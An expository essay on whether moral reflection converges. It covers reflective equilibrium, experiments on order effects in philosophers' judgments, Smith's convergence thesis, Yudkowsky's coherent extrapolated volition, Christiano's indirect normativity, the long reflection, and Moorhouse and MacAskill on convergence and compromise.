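Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett (1980) pointed out a problem with Goodman's original version. Many people believe that a fair coin is more likely to land tails after a run of heads, and some would still accept this rule after thinking about it. By Goodman's standard, the rule would be justified for them, although it is plainly wrong. Stich later argued more generally that people who reason differently may reach different end points, and that they cannot use the method to determine whose is better.

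Philosophers have since used computer models to study how often this happens. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, by Beisbart, Betz and Brun, describes the method exactly enough to simulate, in terms of a person's commitments and a theory that tries to systematize them. *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel 2023) found that simulated reflection increased agreement but did not lead to a unique result. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, by Baumgaertner and Lassiter, used a model in which every individual was guaranteed to reach equilibrium, but found that a community rarely settled on a small number of end points. These results are compatible, because people can agree on much more than before while their complete sets of beliefs still differ.

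Scanlon advises people who reach different end points to retrace their steps. They may have started with different judgments, considered different principles or resolved a conflict differently, and one person may now think that one of their own choices was a mistake. The two versions of Dora could do this easily, and would find that they disagree because they met the trapdoor at different times. If neither person finds a mistake, Scanlon accepts that both views may be equally justified. Freivogel likewise sees reflective equilibrium as a pluralist account of justification. This position is reasonable, but it gives up the idea that reaching equilibrium shows one answer to be correct.

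Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath (2010) raised a more basic difficulty in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?*, which is that following the method perfectly does not ensure a reasonable result. Someone could judge, calmly and with full confidence, that people are sometimes morally required to kill at random. This person could know the relevant facts, have nothing to gain, and still hold the judgment after following every step. A philosopher could require people to start from reasonable judgments, but then that requirement, rather than the method, would account for much of the result's reasonableness.

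One reply compares this person to a scientist with an unshakable belief in creationism, who does not discredit science by following proper procedure and still reaching absurd conclusions. However, fossils can count against creationism whatever the scientist believes, whereas in reflective equilibrium a moral theory changes someone's view only if they come to find it convincing. Another reply is that considering many arguments usually makes a person's views more credible, even if it cannot correct every bad starting point. This seems right for most people, who hold many other judgments that would count against random killing. Scanlon accepts that a person can be well informed, search conscientiously for equilibrium and still not be justified in accepting the principles they reach.

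### The order of the cases

Dora's two end points were invented, but experiments have shown that the order of moral cases can influence professional philosophers. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave moral scenarios in different orders to philosophers, other academics and people without advanced degrees. About 280 of the participants had a master's degree or doctorate in philosophy. Among the philosophers, 54% judged switching and pushing to be equally good or bad when the switch case came first, compared with 73% when pushing came first. The figures were 55% and 71% for other academics, and 53% and 68% for non-academics.

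The order also seemed to affect which principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. Of those who saw the switch case first, 62% endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 46% of those who saw pushing first. Rini, in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, reports a wider gap from the same study, about two-thirds against less than one-third. But the groups Rini compares also saw a second pair of cases in opposite orders, about whether bad luck makes a careless person more blameworthy. The researchers had not predicted that these cases would affect endorsement of the doctrine, so the smaller gap is safer to rely on.

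Rini doubted that the study had tested expertise. Philosophers have usually known these cases for years, so they should have repeated their original opinions, even if those opinions were biased. Since some did not, Rini suspected that they were reporting fleeting or uncertain reactions, which Rawls would not have counted as considered judgments.

A second experiment, reported in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015), addressed this possibility. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each rated the switch case and either the push or the trapdoor case on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Across both groups, the average rating of the switch case was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second,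 a difference of 0.62 standard deviations. Order had a smaller effect on ratings of the trapdoor case (0.31 standard deviations) and the push case (0.18). The table shows how often people gave both cases in a pair the same rating.

| Participants and cases | Switch case first | Switch case second |
|---|---|---|
| All, switch and push | 24% | 45% |
| All, switch and trapdoor | 46% | 70% |
| Ethics specialists, either pair | 26% | 56% |
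| Other philosophers, either pair | 42% | 52% |

The effect was no smaller for specialists in ethics. It looked larger than for other philosophers, but there were only 99 specialists and the difference was not statistically significant. Philosophers who said they had held stable opinions on these issues before the experiment were also affected, which makes Rini's explanation less likely, unless they misjudged how stable their opinions were.

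Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of the case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the rest, with a median of 98 seconds on the first case, but the order of the cases affected their answers just as much. Brief reflection didn't remove the bias from individual judgments. Rawls had far more reflection in mind, and the experiment didn't test whether months of comparing cases and principles would remove it.

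The effect on principles did not reappear. This time, 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after seeing the switch case first and 62% after seeing it second. But only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to the original ones, too few for a proper replication. There was some sign that the choice of cases affected principles, since philosophers who had seen the trapdoor case were more likely than those who had seen the pushing case to say that harming someone face to face is morally better than harming them less personally (32% against 22%). So there is good evidence that irrelevant factors influence philosophers' judgments about cases, but mixed evidence that this influence carries over into their principles.

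Later research suggests that the problem extends beyond one pair of researchers and beyond emotional cases. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes a preregistered experiment that tested five ways of framing moral cases and found a significant effect on both moral philosophers and laypeople. In *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023) studied order effects in cases that put objects at stake instead of people and so lacked the emotional engagement that Singer's explanation emphasizes.

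Order effects may even come from people trying to be consistent. Someone who has just condemned pushing may notice that switching also kills one person to save five, and judge switching more harshly to match. That is a small step toward reflective equilibrium. But people who start with the switch case adjust their view of pushing less, so the same wish for consistency leads to different answers depending on which case comes first. A philosopher who knows this can apply a rerun test to themselves by considering the cases in several orders and distrusting any judgment that changes.

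### Would fully rational people agree?

Real people have limited time and information, so those who reach different moral beliefs might still agree after ideal reflection. Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that the idea of a right action presupposes that they would. On his account, an act is right in some circumstances if everyone would want people to do it in those circumstances, were they fully rational. Fully rational people have all the relevant true beliefs and no relevant false ones, and have made their desires coherent in much the way that Rawls described. Proposals to have AI carry out such reflection, or act on its results, also depend on how far people would agree.

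Smith gave two main reasons to expect convergence. First, when people argue about whether an act is right, they think they are disagreeing about one question. If fully rational people could keep different desires, each side might be describing only what it would want if it were fully rational, and the two would not really be disagreeing. Second, he noted that argument has brought people to agree on matters that once divided them, such as slavery.

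The first reason relies on an assumption people make when they argue, which could be false. Smith accepted this, and held that if fully rational people would not converge, there would be no moral facts of the kind people argue about. The second reason depends on why people came to agree. Argument helped to end slavery, but so did wars, laws and changes in who held power, and later generations grew up with the result. Even if the agreement is correct, it may be weak evidence that reasoning alone would produce agreement elsewhere.

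David Sobel (1999), in *Do the Desires of Rational Agents Converge?*, was among the sceptics who thought Smith had not shown that they would. Allan Gibbard's example of an ideally coherent Caligula illustrates the difficulty. This emperor wants above all to make others suffer, knows every relevant fact, and has no desires that conflict with this aim. Most people would call him monstrous, but it is hard to find a mistake in his reasoning. If there is none, full rationality won't bring him into agreement with anyone who wants to prevent suffering.

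Smith considered a similar figure, a successful criminal who sees reason to get rich however much it harms others, and charged him with intellectual arrogance for holding an opinion that almost everyone rejects. Smith was treating disagreement as evidence of error, as a Delphi panelist might. But other people's desires are evidence of what the criminal would want if fully rational only on the assumption that all fully rational people would want the same things, which is the point in dispute. Dalkey's argument about managers' value judgments had the same gap.

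Differences in taste raise another problem. Smith allowed that one person may have reason to drink wine and another beer, because their preferences are part of their circumstances. Both can agree that anyone who prefers wine has reason to choose it. A sceptic can ask why Caligula's cruelty isn't part of his circumstances too. If it is, everyone might agree that a person with his desires has reason to torture, and convergence would be too easy to support morality. Smith therefore needs a way to separate the desires that reason must correct from those it can leave alone. Requiring coherence doesn't separate them, because Caligula's desires are already coherent.

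## Coherent extrapolated volition and long deliberation about values

If Smith is right that fully rational people would agree about what to do, an AI that could predict their conclusions could use them as its goals. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) proposes that a very powerful AI should work out what people would want under better conditions and act where those wishes agree, a proposal usually called CEV. Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, wanted to keep programmers from writing their own list of moral principles into such an AI, because a mistake in the list could become permanent.

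The proposal distinguishes between decisions and volitions. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is to take box A, but his volition is to take box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolating someone's volition means working out what they would want after changes such as learning a fact they had been missing.

Yudkowsky listed four such changes for humanity. People would know more, think faster and better, be more like the people they wish they were, and have "grown up farther together". As an example of the third, suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, believes hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The AI would conclude that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

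### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky introduced three terms for how far an AI can rely on an extrapolated wish, including spread and muddle. Spread is how unpredictable the wish is, as when the best the AI can do is assign a 30% chance to Fred wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't.

Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now. Fred's wish for box B is at a short distance, because he would agree as soon as he heard where the diamond was. A wish at a medium distance would seem obvious to him only after long education and argument, and he would find a wish at a long distance incomprehensible.

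The AI would look for coherence, which is strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. It would not simply count votes, so a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%.

A Delphi organizer who wants consensus can keep running rounds until the answers are close enough. Yudkowsky's proposed AI would extrapolate people's wishes and then check whether they agree. Where humanity's future depends on decisions people have not yet made, the AI would leave the options open and wait. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, it would stop safely and visibly.

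Coherent extrapolated volition would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thought this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecake.

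Before finishing the paper, Yudkowsky weakened the rules about how much agreement the AI needs. CEV was supposed to be a first step that would let humanity choose something better, and requiring broad agreement could make the programmers' first attempt too hard to replace. A strong enough majority might therefore need the power to rewrite the whole procedure without compromising. He made the rules optional, to be included at the start only if they did not obstruct such a rewrite. This makes early mistakes easier to correct but gives minorities less protection.

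### Growing up together

In Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI would have to predict how people would influence each other as well as how each would think. People learn from one another, and contact with others can make them kinder, so he did not want the AI to extrapolate what people would become if each made every decision alone.

Coherent extrapolated volition deliberately reintroduces social influence. Some of it would be useful, since someone who has never thought about deafness may learn a lot from a deaf neighbor. But simulated neighbors could also pass on an arbitrary norm, as Sherif's participants did in the dark room. The AI would then find strong, clear and unopposed agreement. Spread and muddle would both be low, and they wouldn't reveal the problem because neither measures why people's wishes agree.

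Yudkowsky's main safeguard is that the AI should extrapolate people only in ways they would want. It might leave out influences they would reject, such as the most appealing trash television. Someone who knows they tend to follow the crowd could want the AI to correct for that, but the crowd may have shaped this wish too. A comment on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people's moral views depend heavily on their environment and on how they compete for status. Some of these competitions may lead people to want their current views protected from further reflection.

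Too much of the agreement may also come from the assumption that people grow up together. One comment on *CEV*, a forum post about the tension between coherence and extrapolation, argues that people's ideals differ more than their everyday wishes do, so coherence becomes harder the further the AI extrapolates. The commenter thinks the phrase about growing up together only hides this problem, and suggests combining people's present wishes first and extrapolating the result. That would make agreement easier to find, but it could also hide a real division. Suppose everyone now favors being kind to animals, but half of them would conclude on reflection that this rules out farming. An AI that combined their wishes first would have a single starting point and might never discover the split.

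Yudkowsky discussed a more alarming case, in which 80% of people would grow into selfish adults and 20% would not. The majority might vote to exclude the minority from the procedure, or to make sure they grew up selfish too, which would manufacture consensus by changing the dissenters. Yudkowsky called such a vote a real possibility but refused to forbid it in advance, because programmers who did so would be imposing their own values on everyone else.

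As a last safeguard, Yudkowsky considered appointing one broad-minded person, a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or veto it. The judge's reaction would be hard to interpret. An American from 1800 who saw the United States in 2000 might have been horrified by interracial marriage, and Yudkowsky expected even a very good future to contain things that would horrify people today. A private retest has the same difficulty. People's present selves might reject an answer because it is bad or because they have not yet heard the reasons for it.

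The AI could run a more informative test by extrapolating Fred several times: alone, with his actual neighbors, and in several communities with very different views. If he ended up with the same wish every time, the people around him could not explain it. If the wish appeared only in some communities, the AI would still have to find out whether those communities had given him better reasons or put more pressure on him.

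### One person with unlimited time

In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, proposed a scheme that begins with a single person. He aimed to define a goal precisely enough to give to an AI. The term "indirect normativity" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and means specifying a way of finding the right goal instead of the goal itself.

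1. Programmers define a mathematical model of a particular person's mind, based on data such as brain scans.
2. They define a simulated environment in which this person has unlimited computing power and a very long time to think.
3. At the end, the simulation produces a number.
4. The AI acts so as to make that number as high as possible.

The AI only has to reason about what the person would conclude. It doesn't have to run the simulation, which could take more computing power than the universe contains. People can already guess that the person would disapprove of torture, and a capable AI should be able to as well. Christiano's *Indirect decision theory* gives a simpler definition of the goal, in which the value of a world is how good Christiano would judge it to be after idealized reflection.

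As far as Christiano knew, the 2012 scheme was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

In a LessWrong discussion, *formalizing value extrapolation*, one critic asked whether a person shut in a box for a hundred years to answer a moral question might become mentally ill, or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that someone with unlimited computing power would first make the environment extremely pleasant and create a community to work with, perhaps from copies of themselves or simulations of other people. The critic answered that these early choices could affect all the later ones, so small differences at the start might lead to very different conclusions. The person might also create an attractive companion and put off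 the work forever.

The community creates the same difficulty as growing up together does, and copies of one person would also share that person's prejudices. Simulating other people would help, but the first person would choose whom to simulate, much as the core group of the COVID-19 Delphi nominated many of the panelists.

The procedure could also change someone's values without giving them any new reason. Christiano pointed out that a person who suddenly had infinitely powerful computers would realize their situation was hypothetical, and might then start to think that people in hypothetical situations matter more. That view would be convenient for them and might even be correct, but the setup would have caused the change.

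### The long reflection

Philosophers including William MacAskill and Toby Ord have suggested that living people should do the reflecting. Humanity would first reduce the risk of its own destruction, then spend a long time working out what is valuable before doing anything as consequential as settling other galaxies. They call this period the long reflection. Ord suggested it might last centuries or more, and MacAskill once suggested perhaps a million years.

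Christiano's simulated person could think for a million years while the outside world waited only as long as the AI needed to guess the result. The long reflection would take real time, but everyone could follow the arguments, object to them and change course. It also wouldn't require an AI to predict minds very different from any that exist.

The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, objected that such a pause would be far harder to maintain than its supporters assume. Many irreversible changes happen without anyone deciding on them, because small choices by many people add up within decades to results that would be extremely hard to undo. Preventing a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic means stopping a few exceptional events, but preventing all irreversible change for centuries would require much stronger and more intrusive control over ordinary life.

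Supporters could reply that people need only postpone the largest commitments, such as settling other galaxies. That would take less control, but it would not stop values from drifting through the small changes Hanson describes. Hanson also argued that a society able to sustain such a pause would already have changed a great deal, including in its attitudes to change. People who had lived for centuries under rules against irreversible change might come to value stability because of those rules. If they then agreed that humanity should never leave the solar system, it would be hard to tell whether they had discovered a good reason or adapted to the rules.

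Hanson may have exaggerated how alien a stable society would be. For most of history, people lived in societies that changed very slowly by modern standards, and many people today want to slow or reverse change. But this makes the problem of interpretation worse, since it suggests people can adapt to stability quite easily.

*The Long (Self-)Correction*, a forum post, puts correcting human faults ahead of thinking for longer. It argues that the phrase "long reflection" wrongly suggests that humanity would be fine if it only had more time to think. The greater concern in the post is that people themselves are not safe enough to oversee powerful AI or to serve as the model for its values. If a fault affects how people reflect, as order effects do for moral philosophers, more rounds of deliberation may only make them more consistent about the same mistake.

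### A procedure with a built-in target

A simple calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose v measures someone's view on a moral question, on a scale from 0 to 10. In each round of reflection, they move halfway toward a number g:

new v = 0.5v + 0.5g.

Nobody has to know that g exists. It could come from the arguments the organizer chooses to present, the traits that count as improvements, or the way the procedure resolves conflicts between intuitions and principles. The table shows two procedures applied to two people who start at opposite ends of the scale.

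| Round | Start at 0, g = 2 | Start at 10, g = 2 | Start at 0, g = 7 | Start at 10, g = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 3.5 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4 | 5.25 | 7.75 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3 | 6.125 | 7.375 |
| 10 | 1.998 | 2.008 | 6.993 | 7.003 |

Each round halves the difference between the two people. After ten rounds of either procedure, the difference has fallen from 10 to 10/1,024, or just under 0.01. But people who went through one procedure are now almost 5 points from people who went through the other.

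An observer who saw only the first procedure would have impressive evidence of real agreement, because people with opposite views reached the same answer after ten rounds of reflection. Adding people with other starting views would not expose the problem, since everyone who starts between 0 and 10 would also end up near 2. To expose it, the observer has to vary the procedure as well as the people.

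The number 2 is a fixed point of the first procedure, meaning that a person who starts there stays there. Retesting people privately would not reveal the target either, because people near 2 and people near 7 might all sincerely endorse their answers.

Yudkowsky recognized that different reasonable starting designs for CEV might each lead to a different final design that approves of itself, or might all lead to nearly the same one. He was fairly relaxed about the first case, as long as the result was a good place to live. That is a sensible attitude for someone who wants an acceptable future, but if several different designs would each approve of themselves, a design's self-approval can't show that it is uniquely correct.

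Yudkowsky also saw that programmers could gerrymander the result by trying new designs until one pleased them. He allowed "at least three tries", and noted that choosing among three options gives the programmers about 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58). Choosing among sixteen would give them 4 bits. Varying the procedure to test a result is different, because the tester reports all the answers instead of keeping a favorite.

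### Which idealized self?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2021 that there may be no correct procedure for idealizing a person. He was examining the view that what is valuable for someone is whatever an idealized version of them would value. This view appeals to people who doubt that values exist independently of anyone's attitudes but still think people can be wrong about what they should want. Unlike Smith's account, it allows different people's idealized selves to disagree. Carlsmith worries that even one person may have many idealized selves who disagree with each other.

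Carlsmith imagines becoming a being with a brain the size of a galaxy, to take in all the relevant facts. This being wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines, and insists that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. It can't explain why in terms Carlsmith would understand, which puts its wish at what Yudkowsky calls a long distance. The being may have discovered something precious or gone badly wrong on the way.

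Someone who believes in independent moral facts has a standard for judging the galaxy-sized being, which is whether it has those facts right. The view Carlsmith examined can't use that standard, because the idealized self is supposed to determine the answer. Its defenders therefore need another way to choose the right idealization, and Carlsmith found problems with three options.

One option is to use a standard that doesn't depend on the person, usually full information. But the order in which someone learns the facts might affect which values they end up with, and facts don't tell people how to resolve a conflict between two things they value for their own sake. Suppose reading a certain novel reliably turns altruists into egoists, even though it contains no false claims or errors in logic. An altruist can't tell from the facts alone whether full information should include reading it.

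One option is to let a person's present attitudes decide how they should reflect. But people may be torn about how to reflect as well as what to value, and if their present preferences settle the procedure, those preferences are exempt from criticism. Still, someone might reasonably doubt their favorite method if they found that it would make them give up something they loved.

Letting people's idealized attitudes decide how to idealize them is circular, since they would need to be idealized before they could choose. Requiring only that the final self approve of the process doesn't help much, because brainwashing could produce a self that was grateful for having been brainwashed.

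Longer reflection doesn't solve the problem, because there is no natural place to stop. If ten copies of Carlsmith thinking for a thousand years would be good, a hundred copies thinking for a million years might be better. Another option is to improve people in small steps and have them approve each step before taking the next. This keeps the early changes understandable, but after many steps, the person who approves the last one may have little in common with the person who approved the first.

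Carlsmith still thought idealized selves could be useful. Even if they disagree about much else, hardly any plausible version of Carlsmith would devote its life to eating bricks or maximizing the amount of helium. An answer that nearly all of them reject is probably a mistake for Carlsmith too. Beyond that, Carlsmith thought people would have to decide for themselves which hypothetical advisers to trust. Even if every procedure led to the same self, a person could dislike that self and refuse to follow it.

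This argument limits what proponents can claim for CEV more than it rules CEV out. An AI could act on wishes that persist across many different idealizations and leave the rest open. Yudkowsky's cautious rules would fit this approach well if the AI applied them across procedures as well as across people, though it might then have very little to act on.

### When convergence would be evidence of moral truth

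A moral realist, who believes that moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks, can accept the calculation with g and still reach a more hopeful conclusion. If the moral truth is 7, good procedures should all have a target near 7 because they help people discover it. Agreement among procedures would then be evidence of the moral truth, just as agreement among thermometers of different designs is evidence of the temperature. Each thermometer might be faulty, but the best explanation for their matching readings is that the air is at that temperature.

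The strength of this reply depends on how likely the procedures were to agree if there were no truth to find. Suppose there are 11 possible answers and five procedures all produce 7. If each had reached its answer independently and at random, the chance that the other four would match the first would be 1 in 11⁴, or 1 in 14,641. A realist could reasonably count that agreement as evidence. But if all five designers had grown up in a tradition that favored 7, they might have built that answer into their procedures without noticing, just as a shared background may explain the similar ratings of Dalkey's students.

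Agreement would be better evidence if the procedures and participants had as little in common as possible. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, suggests that people who find moral realism confusing can think of it as a prediction about whether aliens and AIs would converge with humans under the right conditions, or whether only beings who started close together would. Agreement among humans could come from their shared evolution, which aliens would not have in common with them.

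Even then, the agreement might have a practical cause. Societies of very different beings might all value keeping promises because those that didn't would collapse. Realists would therefore do best to look for agreement on questions whose answers don't affect anyone's survival or power. If careful procedures kept producing different answers, realists would also have to count that against realism.

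### Would people converge?

Forethought, a research organization that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, published *Convergence and Compromise* by Moorhouse and MacAskill in August 2025. They asked whether most people with power would come to hold the correct moral view and be motivated to act on it. They thought this unlikely, even if humanity survives and avoids locking in bad decisions early.

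They argued that present moral agreement is weak evidence of future agreement. People with very different values all want health and wealth, because these help with almost any goal, but they may disagree once they have plenty of both. People also have strong incentives to conform. In 1890, after intense pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church reported a divine revelation against polygamy, and the Church gave it up. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, so outward compliance seems to have become sincere belief. Asking today's members again in private would show real conviction but not how it began.

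Finally, people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who set out from the same place will still be close together after each walks 10 meters, but could be very far apart after 100 miles. Forethought compares reflection to a partly random walk through possible views. Suppose two people start with the same view, and each moves one unit up or down at random in every round. After n rounds, the typical distance between them (the square root of the average squared distance) is √(2n), which is about 14 units after 100 rounds and 141 after 10,000. More reflection therefore moves people further apart in this model, unlike in the model with a built-in target.

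Superintelligent AI advisers could correct the factual mistakes and reasoning errors that cause much of today's moral disagreement. They might also let each person simulate billions of reflections from different starting points, which would make the rerun test far more practical. But Moorhouse and MacAskill pointed out that people might choose advisers who share their outlook, as politicians do, or ignore advice that seems alien to them.

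Values can also spread without anyone being persuaded. People who care about the distant future may save more, so their share of the world's wealth could grow. Suppose two groups start out equally rich, but one group's wealth grows by 3% a year and the other's by 2%. After 500 years, the first group would own more than 99% of their combined wealth. An observer who weighted people's views by wealth would see growing agreement even if nobody had changed their mind. The values that spread this way could be generous, selfish or mistaken.

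Moorhouse and MacAskill thought convergence on the correct view was more likely if moral realism is true. But the truth might be so strange that people would not want to act on it, or would avoid learning it. If realism is false, they saw little reason to expect people to converge closely enough. Two people who agreed that only pleasure matters would still have to agree on which of a vast number of possible experiences are best, and how to weigh them.

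These conclusions affect what people should do now. If almost any group would discover the right values and act on them, it would matter much less who held power. Moorhouse and MacAskill were surprised by how many readers of early drafts thought that even a global dictator would probably discover and act on the right values. If reflection doesn't reliably converge, humanity has to do more than survive. The Effective Altruism Forum devoted a week in April 2026 to the series, and Tremlett (2026), in *Better Futures Highlight Week*, presented the choice as between avoiding near-term catastrophes and improving the futures in which people survive.

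### Compromise without agreement

Moorhouse and MacAskill were more hopeful about trade between people who continue to disagree. Suppose two equally powerful groups are dividing 1,000 galaxies. One wants only to build a good society in the Milky Way, and the other wants to fill as many galaxies as possible with happy beings. If they divide the galaxies equally at random, the first group has a 50% chance of getting the Milky Way, and the second gets half of what it wants. If they trade, the first group gets the Milky Way for certain, and the second gets the other 999 galaxies, or 99.9% of what it wants.

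Neither group has to change its mind or pretend to agree. The result is a settlement, like the one friends reach when choosing a restaurant. Groups can also combine what they value. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could create a society that is both blissful and wise.

Trade works less well when both groups want as many resources as possible for incompatible purposes. Two groups that value worship but have different gods may gain less from trading with each other than from trading with environmentalists. Threats could also undo the benefits of trade. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless people who do care hand over resources. Whether or not those people gave in, the world could then be worse for them than if the person threatening them had never existed.

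The possibility of trade led MacAskill to raise his estimate of the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, from less than 1% of what it could be to between 5% and 10%. These are rough personal estimates that depend on which moral view is correct and on whether people can prevent threats.

The outcome of a compromise also depends on the procedure. Under majority rule, most people could ban something that matters little to them but a lot to a minority. The result of bargaining depends on each group's power, what happens if talks fail, and when the talks take place. People who would be satisfied with modest wealth today might want as many galaxies as they could get once they were enormously rich. An organizer who chose the voting rule or the date could therefore influence the settlement as much as the built-in target influenced reflection, even if everyone bargained honestly and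 accepted the result.
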